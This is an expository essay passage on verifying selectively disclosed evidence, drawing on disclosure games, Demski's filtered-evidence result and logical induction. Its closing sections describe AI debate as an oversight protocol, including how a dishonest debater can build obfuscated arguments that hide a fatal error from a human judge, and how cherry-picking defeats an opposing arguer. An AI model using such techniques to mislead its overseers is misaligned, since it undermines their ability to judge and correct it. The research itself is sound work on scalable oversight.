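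Here the verifier doesn't need to know the selection rule in advance, because it can work out the rule from the proposer's interests. This makes the result stronger than the corrections for the digits, but it also depends on each side expecting the other to reason correctly.

### Do people draw the sceptical inference?

Laboratory experiments suggest that many people are not sceptical enough about information that is withheld from them. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the full disclosure that theory predicts, known as unravelling, did not occur.

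Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Senders withheld bad news because they expected receivers not to assume the worst. Receivers also acted in line with their own beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. The problem was therefore mainly in receivers' beliefs about silence, which is also where an uncorrected estimator goes wrong.

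When some verifiers are trusting, it is also harder for the others to know what to infer. Suppose a proposer can show or hide a single digit and wants verifiers' estimates of it to be high. Half of all verifiers take silence to mean 4.5, and the other half know this and reason correctly. The proposer will then hide a 0, 1 or 2 and show anything higher, so the careful verifiers should interpret silence as 1, not 0. The average estimate after silence is 2.75, so the proposer has no reason to show a 2.

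### When silence has an innocent explanation

Even if everyone reasons correctly, unravelling can also stop when the proposer may have nothing to disclose. A proposer with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied this case, which *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes as a model with a positive probability of a null outcome.

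The digits can illustrate this. Suppose the verifier thinks there is an even chance that the proposer has calculated any given digit, and the proposer cannot prove that it hasn't. In equilibrium the proposer hides digits from 0 to 3 and shows those of 4 or more. A digit is unseen either because the proposer hasn't calculated it, which has probability ½ and leaves an average of 4.5, or because it has and the digit is 3 or less, which has probability ½ × 4/10 = ⅕ and leaves an average of 1.5. The verifier should therefore value it at

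(½ × 4.5 + ⅕ × 1.5) / (½ + ⅕) ≈ 3.64.

A proposer with a 3 gains by hiding it and one with a 4 gains by showing it, so neither side has a reason to change.

If the proposer has calculated all twenty digits, it shows the eleven that are 4 or more, which add up to 68. The verifier adds nine times 3.64 and gets about 101, which is 23 too high. The verifier reasoned correctly, but the proposer exploited its reasonable doubt about what the proposer knew. If the verifier had believed the proposer was 90 per cent likely to have calculated each digit, the proposer would have hidden only the 0s and 1s, and the estimate would have been about 88.

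A verifier's doubt about how much research a proposer has done can also change how much the proposer does. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* reports that Henry (2009) studied proposers who choose in advance how much costly research to do. When the verifier can't see how much they did, the proposers may do more than they otherwise would, to counter the suspicion that they are showing only part of it.

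A proposer with a large amount of data can do better than showing only the most favourable items. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) considers verifiers who don't know how much data the proposer had or whether it left any out. The proposer's best strategy is then, approximately, to claim a somewhat inflated result and show a large set of data that looks the way honest data would if the claim were true. In Yudkowsky's coin example, someone who flips a coin that lands tails two thirds of the time will get about 333 heads and 667 tails in 1,000 flips. If they show all the heads and only 167 of the tails, the listener sees 500 flips, two thirds of them heads, as expected from a heads-biased coin. The listener couldn't detect the selection from those 500 flips without knowing that there were 1,000.

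Sometimes no one could show a verifier everything. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a firm that can disclose so many measures of its business that investors can never be sure they have seen all the relevant ones.

### When the proposer can show only a few facts

A limit on how much the proposer can show also prevents unravelling, because the verifier can no longer assume that an omitted fact is unfavourable. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) ask what a listener should infer from the statement that three named voters out of ten support candidate A. If it comes from a friend with no stake in the result, the three are probably typical, and A will probably win. If it comes from someone who wants the listener to expect a win for A, it is weak evidence, because such a speaker could truthfully name three supporters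 about 94.5 per cent of the time if each voter were equally likely to support either candidate.

The verifier can still improve its decisions by committing to a rule about which facts it will accept. In another of their examples, each of five facts is equally likely to support the speaker's request or not. The verifier wants to accept the request if at least three facts support it, but the speaker can show only two. If any two supporting facts are enough, the verifier wrongly accepts whenever exactly two facts support the request, which happens in 10 of the 32 possible cases.

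Glazer and Rubinstein reduce this to 5 in 32 by having the listener accept only if the speaker shows two neighbouring facts, such as the second and third. The listener wrongly accepts in the four cases where exactly two facts support the speaker and they are neighbours. It wrongly rejects in one case, where only facts 1, 3 and 5 support the speaker, because no two of them are neighbours. A different rule lowers the error to 4 in 32. The listener puts facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and accepts only if the speaker shows two facts from the same group. Any three supporting facts must include two from one group, so the listener never wrongly rejects. It wrongly accepts only in the four cases where exactly two facts support the speaker and both are in the same group.

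These rules work because a speaker with a strong case has more facts to choose from and is more likely to have a pair that qualifies. The listener doesn't need to find out what the speaker is hiding, but it has to announce the rule in advance and ignore pairs that don't qualify, even if they would otherwise be equally good evidence.

### Letting the verifier choose what to examine

The verifier may do better still by choosing the facts itself. If it sees five of the twenty square-root digits, picked at random, and counts each of the other fifteen as 4.5, its estimates of their sum will average 87, with a standard deviation of about 6. A proposer wanting a high estimate would show 9, 9, 8, 8 and 6, which gives 107.5, and one wanting a low estimate would show four 0s and a 1, which gives 68.5. Of the 15,504 possible sets of five, only one gives an estimate as high as 107.5.

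The average is 87 rather than 78 because these twenty digits happen to average 3.9, while the verifier assumes 4.5 for those it hasn't seen. It could instead multiply the average of its five digits by twenty. That estimate would be right on average, but its standard deviation would be about 24, so it would usually be further from the truth than the current method. With a larger sample, it would be the better method. Random selection removes the danger that extrapolating had when the proposer chose the examples.

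A random sample doesn't use what the proposer knows, though. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who can check one fact and wants to learn as much as possible from a speaker who knows them all. The speaker always wants the listener to accept, and can say anything before the listener checks. In one example, an employer wants to hire an applicant only if their average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one of the previous employers.

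Suppose performance in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire if the two add up to at least 1. An employer who always asks about the first job and hires if the answer is at least ½ makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the applicant chooses which job to be asked about and the employer requires a score of at least ⅔, the error rate falls to one sixth, the lowest any rule can achieve. The higher standard compensates for the applicant's choice of the better job. If the employer let the applicant choose but kept the standard at ½, the error rate would still be a quarter.

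Sometimes the listener should choose at random what to check. In another example, two witnesses have testified against a suspect, and the judge wants to release the suspect only if their accounts differ. The judge can investigate only one witness. If each witness is equally likely to give any of ten accounts, the judge learns nothing from one account about whether the other matches it. A judge who releases everyone is wrong in the 10 per cent of cases where the accounts match.

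The judge can do better by asking the suspect's lawyer to describe both accounts, then tossing a coin to decide which witness to check. If the accounts match, the lawyer has to misdescribe at least one of them to claim that they differ, and the judge will catch this at least half the time. If they differ, the lawyer can tell the truth and pass either check. This reduces the error to 5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent under the best rule without randomization. The lawyer has to commit to both descriptions without knowing which one the judge will check, so the judge learns more than a single check could reveal. In their 2006 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that randomization has no such advantage when the speaker chooses which evidence to present.

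Even the best rule has a limit, which Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. Suppose one speaker's request is justified and two others' are not. One of these two shares the first fact with the justified speaker, and the other shares the second. Both can make the same claim as the justified speaker, and whichever single fact the listener then checks, one of them will pass. The probabilities of a wrong decision about the three speakers must therefore add up to at least 1.

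With two facts and one check, the listener can always keep the overall error to at most one third. If a proportion δ of requests is justified, rejecting everything gives an error of δ. Checking one fact at random lets through at most half of the unjustified requests, for an error of at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these two errors is at most one third.

This guarantee weakens as a claim covers more facts. If a claim covers twenty facts and only one is false, a single random check will miss it 19 times in 20. By the same reasoning as before, the guaranteed maximum error rises to 19/39, or almost one half. More checks help, but a proposer may need only a few lies. For example, the proposer in the digit example could claim that three of the 0s are 9s, which would raise the total from 78 to 105. Five random checks would miss all three lies about 40 per cent of the time, and ten would miss them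 about 11 per cent.

### Facts that the verifier cannot ask about

A verifier can only choose to examine things it knows exist. An employer can call either of the two previous employers an applicant lists, but not a third whom the applicant never mentioned. The digits are an easy case because the verifier knows from the definition of the sum that there are exactly twenty.

Even a complete list of cases may not help a verifier if the important ones are rare. Christiano and colleagues consider a circuit that outputs 1 on a tiny proportion of its possible inputs. Telling whether that proportion is 2⁻²⁵⁶ or 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ random samples, although for many circuits a heuristic argument could distinguish the two far more quickly. On questions like this, a verifier can't replace the proposer's arguments with random checks.

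The verifier also can't draw an argument at random, because there is no list of all the arguments that bear on a mathematical question. Someone who has never thought about parity won't ask whether it affects the number of prime pairs of the form (x, x + 1). The verifier can't follow Milgrom's buyer and assume the worst about whatever it hasn't seen, either. If it always assumed that there was an argument as damaging as the parity one, it would reject every heuristic estimate, including the good ones.

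A verifier can still use one argument to work out what else to ask for. If it has heard only how divisibility by 2 affects twin primes, it will estimate too many pairs. But if it notices that a similar argument would apply to any other prime, it can ask for the effects of 3, 5, 7 and so on, and correct its estimate even if the proposer had planned to stop at 2.

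## Can a verifier with limited computing power make that inference?

To correct for selection, a verifier has to work out what the proposer's choice of statements implies. This took a few lines of arithmetic for the coin and the twenty digits. Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that it can be impossible, even if the selection rule is so simple that the verifier can predict each statement before the proposer makes it. He names four conditions that one might expect a Bayesian verifier to meet and concludes that no verifier meets them all.

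### The four conditions

The proposer makes statements one at a time. The verifier has separate credences in X and in "the proposer claims X at time t".

- **A rich hypothesis space.** A set of statements is computably enumerable if some program lists its members one after another, perhaps forever. For any such set, the verifier gives some positive probability to the hypothesis that the proposer is listing it.
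- **Belief in the proposer's honesty.** If the verifier thinks the proposer might claim X at time t, its credence in X given that claim is 1. The proposer may leave things out but never says anything false.
- **Minimal consistency.** The credences in X and not-X never add up to more than 1.
- **Computability.** A program can calculate the verifier's credence in any statement to any accuracy.

The first condition doesn't require the verifier to imagine a proposer with more computing power than it has. The proposer might repeat "1 = 1" for years while a long computation runs and then announce the result, and a slower verifier could keep up with that.

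The third condition is far weaker than the coherence that Demski's trolling theorem assumes. A verifier could satisfy the condition and still assign a higher credence to "X and Y" than to X.

Any three of the conditions are compatible, as these examples show:

| Condition dropped | A verifier that meets the other three |
|---|---|
| Rich hypothesis space | Eisenstat's, which expects the proposer to settle every statement eventually and so gives no chance to one who only ever lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic |
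| Honesty | one that predicts the proposer's statements well but keeps a credence of ½ in every statement of arithmetic |
| Minimal consistency | one that gives every statement, and its negation, a credence of 1 |
| Computability | one with unlimited computing power |

### Why no verifier meets all four

1. **The verifier considers a certain hypothesis.** Call it H: the proposer is running a particular program that lists all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and nothing else. Suppose the verifier gives H a probability of one in a million.
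2. **H can pass 50 per cent.** If each statement is twice as likely under H as under its rivals, twenty statements multiply the odds by about 1.05 million and bring the credence in H to 51.2 per cent. Some rivals will agree with H for longer, such as "the proposer lists theorems until the thousandth statement and then switches to something else". But the total probability of the rivals that still fit shrinks towards zero as the statements continue, so H eventually passes 50 per cent anyway.
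3. **The verifier now expects every theorem.** Each theorem T has a place on the list, perhaps an astronomically late one. The credence that the proposer will claim T is therefore at least the credence in H.
4. **Honesty turns expected claims into beliefs.** Whatever the proposer claims is true, so the credence in T is also above 50 per cent.
5. **Refutable statements fall below 50 per cent.** The negation of a refutable statement is a theorem, so its credence is above 50 per cent, and minimal consistency does the rest.
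6. **The credences separate theorems from refutable statements.** No program can do that, so no program can calculate the credences.

Approximate credences don't help. If the credence in H is 51.2 per cent, every theorem gets at least 51.2 per cent and every refutable statement at most 48.8 per cent, so a calculation accurate to one percentage point would distinguish theorems from refutable statements.

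The problem arises even if the verifier never meets such a proposer, because the conflict is already present in its initial beliefs. If its beliefs are computable, it could calculate in advance what it would believe after hearing those statements, and step 6 rules that out too.

Demski kept the argument informal and labelled the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)". At least two details need repair, and both look fixable. As worded, the first condition covers lists that contain both a statement and its negation. An honest proposer could never produce such a list, so a formal version should exclude them. Step 4 also assumes that the credence in T is at least as high as the credence in "the proposer claims T, and T is true". That is an ordinary law of probability, but minimal consistency doesn't include it.

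### Predicting each statement without knowing the whole list

H can be easy to use for prediction, because the verifier only has to run the proposer's program one step further to get the next statement. Finding its credence in T is harder, because it has to know whether T appears anywhere on the list. If the shortest proof of T has 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50, a plain search may have to go through about 50¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and if T has no proof, the search never ends.

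One commenter under the post asked why the verifier couldn't be wrong about what H implies. It might be confident that the proposer is listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic and yet give only a 1 per cent chance to the proposer ever claiming T, and 99 per cent to not-T. People are often in this position. Demski replied that Bayesian probability doesn't allow this, because a Bayesian who believes a hypothesis must already believe everything it implies, even before working it out.

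The commenter then suggested that the result has little to do with filtered evidence, because the difficulty comes from having to reason now about everything an endless process will produce. That seems largely right, since the proposer in the proof hides nothing permanently and does not try to mislead. Demski partly agreed, and wrote that as research the result would be better framed as a limit on giving Eisenstat's prior a richer ability to learn. The result still affects the remedy in the previous section, because a verifier that corrects for selection needs a model of the proposer, and the proof shows that an accurate model may imply more than the verifier can compute.

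Another commenter illustrated the difficulty with an example. Bob and Carol take turns asking Alice a question, letting her answer, and then revealing the correct answer. Alice can learn that the revealed answers are reliable, which lets her answer any question she has heard before. She can also learn to simulate Carol in real time, which lets her answer whatever Carol asks. Now suppose Bob asks about a theorem that Carol won't reach for a billion years. Alice has never heard the answer, and simulating Carol's current turn doesn't provide it. She would have to combine her two pieces of knowledge by running her simulation of Carol a billion years ahead and trusting the result. That takes far more computation than using either piece alone, but a Bayesian who accepts both pieces has to accept the combination as well.

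### Hidden causes in finite models

Finite lists remove the impossibility, because a program could in principle check everything, but the calculation may still take far too long. Demski's weaker claim is that inferring hidden causes from selected outputs can be intractable even in a finite model.

Suppose a proposer picks two secret primes of 300 digits each and publishes their product. If the second-to-last digit of the smaller prime is even, the proposer shows the verifier a randomly chosen trial of a drug. If it is odd, the proposer shows the most favourable of ten trials. The verifier knows this procedure and the published number, and sees one favourable trial. The number determines which rule the proposer followed, so a perfect Bayesian would know how much weight to give the trial. A verifier that can't factor the number has the same information, but has to treat the two rules as about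 equally likely before seeing the trial.

Few proposers choose their selection rule this way, but *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, which RationalDino posted in 2023 as a response to Demski, claims that ordinary readers face a similar difficulty. News sources fall into two camps, each trying to persuade the reader. The reader knows that each camp has some reliable sources reporting filtered versions of the same events, but doesn't know how reliable any particular source is. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable, so each set of beliefs supports itself.

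The post treats the reader's beliefs as a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain facts with probabilities for how each depends on the others. Updating such a network exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that a fast method that worked on every network would also solve a huge family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Approximating a credence to within any fixed error below 50 percentage points is just as hard. Always answering "50 per cent" is never off by more than 50 points, and no known fast method can guarantee much better in the worst case. According to the post, one more report may be enough to flip the reader's confidence from one camp to the other, and the reader can't feasibly work out which report should do it.

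These theorems concern the networks that are hardest to update, and the post doesn't show that news produces such networks. One commenter asked for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof. The request matters because many Bayesian networks are easy to update. If every source reported on different facts, the network could be a simple tree, and a reader could update it exactly with a few calculations per source. Updating becomes harder when many sources report on the same facts, because a change in belief about one fact changes the reader's trust in several sources, which changes beliefs about other facts. If each source is either reliable or unreliable, ten sources have 1,024 possible combinations and a hundred have about 10³⁰. A clever method might avoid going through every combination, but no known method does so for all networks.

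A second commenter said that if updating on anything is intractable, the claim about partisan news isn't very interesting. The reply was that a fast approximation exists when no belief in a network has a probability near 0 or 1, and that the two mutually exclusive belief systems make updating hard here. That makes the claim more specific but leaves more to prove. Individual news reports are rarely decisive, but ten independent reports that each favour one side by 2 to 1 together favour it by 1,024 to 1, so a large body of weak evidence can act like a few near-certainties.

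Readers also have options that the model leaves out. One suggestion in the thread was to let neither camp persuade you and assume that both have many flaws. This prevents the flip, but gives up what the reader could learn from reliable sources. A more useful suggestion was to stop treating news outlets as black boxes. A reader can compare the coverage with the text of a proposed law, a court's ruling or a scientific paper, and anything the coverage left out is direct evidence about the selection rule. Suppose a reader thinks it 99 to 1 that a camp is reliable, then checks three of its articles against the original documents and finds a serious omission in each. If each omission is ten times as likely from an unreliable camp, and the three are independent, the odds fall to 99 to 1,000, or about a 9 per cent chance that the camp is reliable. The reader can work this out without solving the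 whole network.

### Can the Bayesian treatment be saved?

Demski argues that giving up the second condition, on the grounds that nobody is perfectly honest, would help little. If the verifier even considers perfect honesty possible, its credences on the assumption that the proposer is honest would be uncomputable, which is nearly as bad. Demski added in the comments that discussions of filtered evidence normally assume the evidence is true, so weakening honesty would depart radically from the standard treatment.

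The result also holds if the verifier moderately distrusts the proposer. Suppose the verifier would give any claim it heard a credence of at least 90 per cent. Once it is 60 per cent confident in H, its credence in each theorem is at least 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent, and the rest of the proof still holds. To avoid the result, a verifier that has become nearly certain of H must consider some of the proposer's future claims barely more likely to be true than false, although all the claims so far have been true. Demski finds it unsatisfying that such a verifier can't even suspect that the proposer is perfectly honest, and thinks it would be better if a verifier could suspect this and use approximations to reason about it.

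A defender could instead say that ideals don't have to be computable. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a well-known example, the universal semimeasure. No program can compute it, but it predicts sequences about as well as any computable method and is still useful as a model of good prediction. The Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence could likewise be a standard that real verifiers approach by simulating the proposer for longer and longer. This defence keeps the standard, but a verifier that has simulated a million steps without finding T still can't tell whether to continue, and it never knows how far its credence is from the ideal one.

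The strongest reply is that the treatment works in the cases people usually apply it to, such as the Monty Hall problem. There, as in the digit example, the proposer can make only a limited number of statements and the verifier considers only a few selection rules. Demski's result doesn't apply to these cases because they don't have a rich hypothesis space. A verifier can choose to use only such small models, but it will then never recognize a proposer whose rule lies outside them. That limitation may be acceptable when a barrister is choosing among twelve witnesses, but it is more serious for a verifier that hopes to learn from whatever mathematics it is shown, which is the case that interested Demski.

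### Learning from the mistakes instead

Demski's alternative is logical induction, the market of efficient traders described earlier. It has no model of the selection rule, but a trader can profit from any systematic mistake. A trader doesn't need to bet on every sentence. In one example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader only compares the prices of φ and not-not-φ, then buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive. As with Alice, a market can contain one trader that trades on the fact that the proposer is honest and another that can predict its next statement, without the price of every future theorem rising at once.

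Suppose that every week a proposer picks a new conjecture and releases a theorem that makes it look likely. The price rises to 70 cents each time, but only one in five of the conjectures turns out to be true. A trader who sells a share after each release makes 50 cents a week on average. The trader doesn't have to know how the proposer finds its theorems, or even that there is a proposer. If the pattern continued and the conjectures were settled reasonably soon, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the market has to stop overpricing the conjectures.

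Garrabrant and colleagues prove part of this. They show that a logical inductor exists for any growing list of statements that a program can produce, including a proposer's list. They also prove that if the truth of a series of statements looks random to every reasoner with about as much computing time as the inductor's market, the market's prices approach the frequency with which the statements are true. For example, the price of the statement that a given late digit of π is a 7 is about 10 per cent. This is close to the result required for the weekly conjectures.

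There is no theorem specifically about filtered evidence, though, and the general results don't quite supply one. The result about frequencies applies to series that an efficient program can generate, and a proposer who searches hard for misleading cases may produce a series that no efficient program could. Traders also receive only the date and the history of prices, so they would have to detect a release from its effect on prices or reconstruct the list themselves. The trader in the example has to identify which conjecture the proposer is promoting this week, and nothing guarantees that it can.

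The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so a verifier might go through an enormous number of weekly conjectures before its prices improved. A proposer who wants to mislead a verifier about just one conjecture leaves no series of mistakes from which a trader could profit.

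## Does an opposing arguer correct the selection?

A verifier that can't work out a proposer's selection rule could bring in a second proposer who argues for the opposite answer. Each proposer then presents whatever moves the verifier's estimate toward its own answer, and the verifier takes both sets of arguments at face value.

The twenty square-root digits show the appeal of an opposing arguer. A lone proposer who needed an estimate of at least 100 reached 102.5 by proving two 9s and an 8. Suppose an opponent answers each proof by proving the lowest remaining digit. The first 9 raises the estimate from 90 to 94.5, and the opponent's first 0 returns it to 90. The estimate never exceeds 94.5, so the proposal fails. The estimate falls to 86 after five exchanges and reaches the true total of 78 after ten.

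### When competition is enough

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, in cases where the verifier can check what the parties report. A verifier may not need competition if it knows which facts exist, knows what each party wants and reasons well about silence, because its scepticism can then make a single informant disclose everything. If the verifier lacks that knowledge or skill, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even remove the need for either when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

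The digits suggest why. A wrong estimate can't last if one party prefers the truth to it and can prove the truth. Suppose the verifier is about to settle on 102.5. The party that wants a low estimate prefers the true value, 78, and can establish it by proving all twenty digits. If the verifier were about to settle on 60, the party that wants a high estimate could do the same.

This reasoning assumes that for every error, some party has an interest in exposing it. But two companies fighting over a patent may both want to hide from the public that the product is dangerous. The reasoning also assumes that each party knows all the evidence and can present all of it, which is rarely possible for a long mathematical question.

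### A debate that moves away from the truth

Christiano and colleagues consider a debate in which two sides take turns and each argument has a limited length. They show that the resulting estimate can be wrong by any amount. Their example is again the infinite series with terms f(x)/xˢ, where s is between ½ and 1. This time, each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average of these values is 0, so the estimator starts at 0, and the series almost surely has a finite value. With s = ⅔, the standard deviation of that value is about 2.7. Each argument is a calculation of one term, and all arguments have the same length.

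The high side shows the 2s in order, because the earliest terms are the largest. The low side does the same with the −1s.

1. About one term in three is a 2, so the kth 2 is near position 3k. It adds 2/(3k)ˢ to the estimate.
2. About two terms in three are −1s, so the kth −1 is near position 3k/2. It subtracts 1/(3k/2)ˢ, which equals 2ˢ/(3k)ˢ.
3. The kth exchange therefore changes the estimate by (2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ × 1/kˢ.

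The factor (2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ is positive because s is less than 1. The sum of 1/kˢ over all k is infinite for the same reason, so the estimate grows without limit. With s = ⅔ the factor is about 0.198, which gives these figures:

| Exchanges | Estimate if only the high side speaks | Estimate after the debate | Debate estimate in standard deviations of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 26.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
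| 10,000 | 59.8 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 286 | 59 | 22 |

The opponent helps by cancelling about 79 per cent of what the high side adds, but the remaining 21 per cent grows as the debate goes on. After 1,000 exchanges, the verifier would usually have done better to ignore both sides and keep its estimate at 0.

After 1,000 exchanges, the high side has shown all the 2s up to about position 3,000 in the series, while the low side has shown all the −1s only up to about position 1,500. Neither side has mentioned the roughly 1,000 −1s between those positions. Their total, roughly −6, accounts for the error.

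The same problem can occur with a finite sum, such as one of 10,000 terms that are each 2 with probability 1/3 or −1 with probability 2/3. The sum's standard deviation is about 141. In each exchange, the side arguing for a high sum reveals a 2 and the side arguing for a low sum reveals a −1. After 1,000 exchanges the verifier's estimate is +1,000, which is on average about seven standard deviations too high. If the low side can continue after the high side runs out of 2s, the estimate eventually becomes correct, but by then the verifier has seen every term.

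Debate would have worked if positive and negative terms had been equally common and equally large. In the earlier series of +1s and −1s, the kth positive and kth negative terms are usually close together and nearly cancel, so the debate's estimate approaches the true value. Christiano and colleagues add that even a proved bound doesn't make debate work in general. By combining the unequal terms with a clipped series, they can construct a debate whose estimate swings back and forth forever.

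### Equal turns and equal searching

One fix for this example is to give the low side two turns for each turn of the high side. Once the high side has shown 1,000 terms, the two sides together have covered the first 3,000 positions. The estimate is the sum of those terms, and the rest of the series typically changes that sum by only about 0.6. But the verifier has to know in advance that −1s are twice as common as 2s. For most questions, it won't know how many arguments each side has left or how much each one is worth.

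In some models of litigation, an opposing arguer can correct the selection. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996), two litigants pay to produce statistical evidence and show the jury only part of it. The jury naively treats what it sees as a random sample and starts with a biased view of the case. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

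Two opposing selections can combine into a representative sample. Suppose a coin lands heads two thirds of the time and each litigant flips it 300 times. One shows only heads, about 200 of them, and the other shows only tails, about 100. The jury sees about 300 flips, two thirds of them heads, which is the correct proportion. If the judge allowed each side exactly 100 flips, the jury would see equal numbers of heads and tails. The selections cancel when both sides search equally hard and show everything favourable that they find. In Christiano and colleagues' debate, the sides get equal turns, so the side with more numerous but weaker arguments must omit most of them.

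The court could also investigate for itself instead of relying on the litigants for evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an estimate that uses each party's most favourable piece of evidence with one that averages a neutral sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is neutral, and neither method is always better.

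Suppose the evidence consists of twenty numbers, and a court wants to know the average of the process that generated them. If the numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the midpoint of the highest and lowest is a better estimate than the average of all twenty. The midpoint is typically off by about 3.3, and the average by about 6.5. But in Christiano and colleagues' example, each number is either 2 or −1 and the true average is 0. The midpoint is then almost always 0.5, and adding more numbers will not correct the error.

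More evidence does help in a different model of a trial. In *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016), each party constructs its own interpretation of the evidence, and the court tries to pick the interpretation more likely to have generated it. An extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does. The court's decisions favour the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation, but this bias disappears as evidence accumulates. The court judges both interpretations against the same evidence, whereas a longer record can make the error larger when each debater chooses which evidence the verifier sees.

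### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate has a second weakness, unrelated to selection. It emerged from research on AI debate, a proposal to have two AI systems argue before a human judge who couldn't settle the question alone. The full argument may be too long to write out in a form that a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be true even when the AI's own calculation is short. The debaters therefore explore only part of the argument. One breaks a claim into subclaims, the other picks a subclaim to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach something the judge can check.

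In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested this kind of debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

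An example from formal logic shows how to hide an error. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F. They pick an unrelated statement A that nobody can settle and that seems equally likely to be true or false, and make two claims: "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which. To defend "A", the debater picks another such statement, B, and makes two further claims:

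- B implies A.
- If B implies A, then A.

They defend "A implies F" in the same way with a third statement, C. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of 1,024 claims is false. A judge who checks a claim at random will find it correct 1,023 times out of 1,024.

An honest argument can look almost the same as a misleading one. It may be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one step is probably wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano could construct misleading arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they studied, and saw no easy way for a judge to tell them from honest ones. They conclude that a judge may be able to trust only arguments small enough for a random search to find any flaw, and arguments robust enough to survive a few flaws.

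Unlike an obfuscated argument, cherry-picking contains no false step to find. The low side in the debate over the series could easily show another −1 but has no turns left, whereas the honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has unlimited objections to make and doesn't know which one is right.

Barnes and Christiano did find a problem closer to cherry-picking, which they call misleading implications. A dishonest debater makes only correct claims, but together they suggest a false conclusion. The original rules required the honest debater to dispute one of the claims, so the honest debater had no way to object. Barnes and Christiano added a question about which answer is better given everything said in the round, and the honest debater can use it to explain what is missing. With this question, the low side could point out that it has 1,000 more −1s to show. To benefit, the verifier would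 have to reason about which terms the debaters had left out, and a heuristic estimator doesn't do that.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to locate the error. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, is a debater, not a heuristic estimator in the earlier sense. He gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

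If Alice says the probability is too low, she gains when the subclaim holds up and loses when it fails. The amount she gains or loses is the size of Bob's error. In the middle rounds, the protocol checks Bob's earlier probability against what his new, more detailed probabilities imply. In the last round, it checks his probability against human judgement. The stakes rise each round so that an honest Alice who finally exposes Bob's error gains more than she has lost so far.

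Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a huge number is prime. The number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime and divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain it as far as anyone can tell. For each range, she claims that it contains no factor, so nine of her ten subclaims are true and one is false. Under the old rules, Bob had to name the false one. He could only guess, so he would pick a true one nine times out of ten.

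Under the new rules, Bob answers that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice has to pick one and say that 90 per cent is wrong. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she averages zero and could do better only if she could find the factor.

Both parts of the main theorem depend on how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In their example, the claim is that a majority of published studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the claim requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For an argument that fails if any one of 100 steps fails, ρ is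 100.

- **An honest prover can win.** Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable at every step. Then her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels in the argument.
- **A dishonest prover loses on average.** For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power limits her average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the proportion of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error that extra computing power can shrink.

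Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, provided that she can find stable arguments. The second part does not need stability. If the only available argument for a true answer is fragile, the protocol rejects it, which misses a truth but does not accept a falsehood. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

Several limits matter in practice. If every step of an argument has to hold and Alice repeatedly splits it in two, ρ is 2 at each level, and a million steps take about twenty levels. Her guaranteed payoff for honesty is then only about one in two million. The upper bound on the computing power Bob needs also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With twelve subclaims, this factor is about 69 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know how close the bound is to what Bob really needs.

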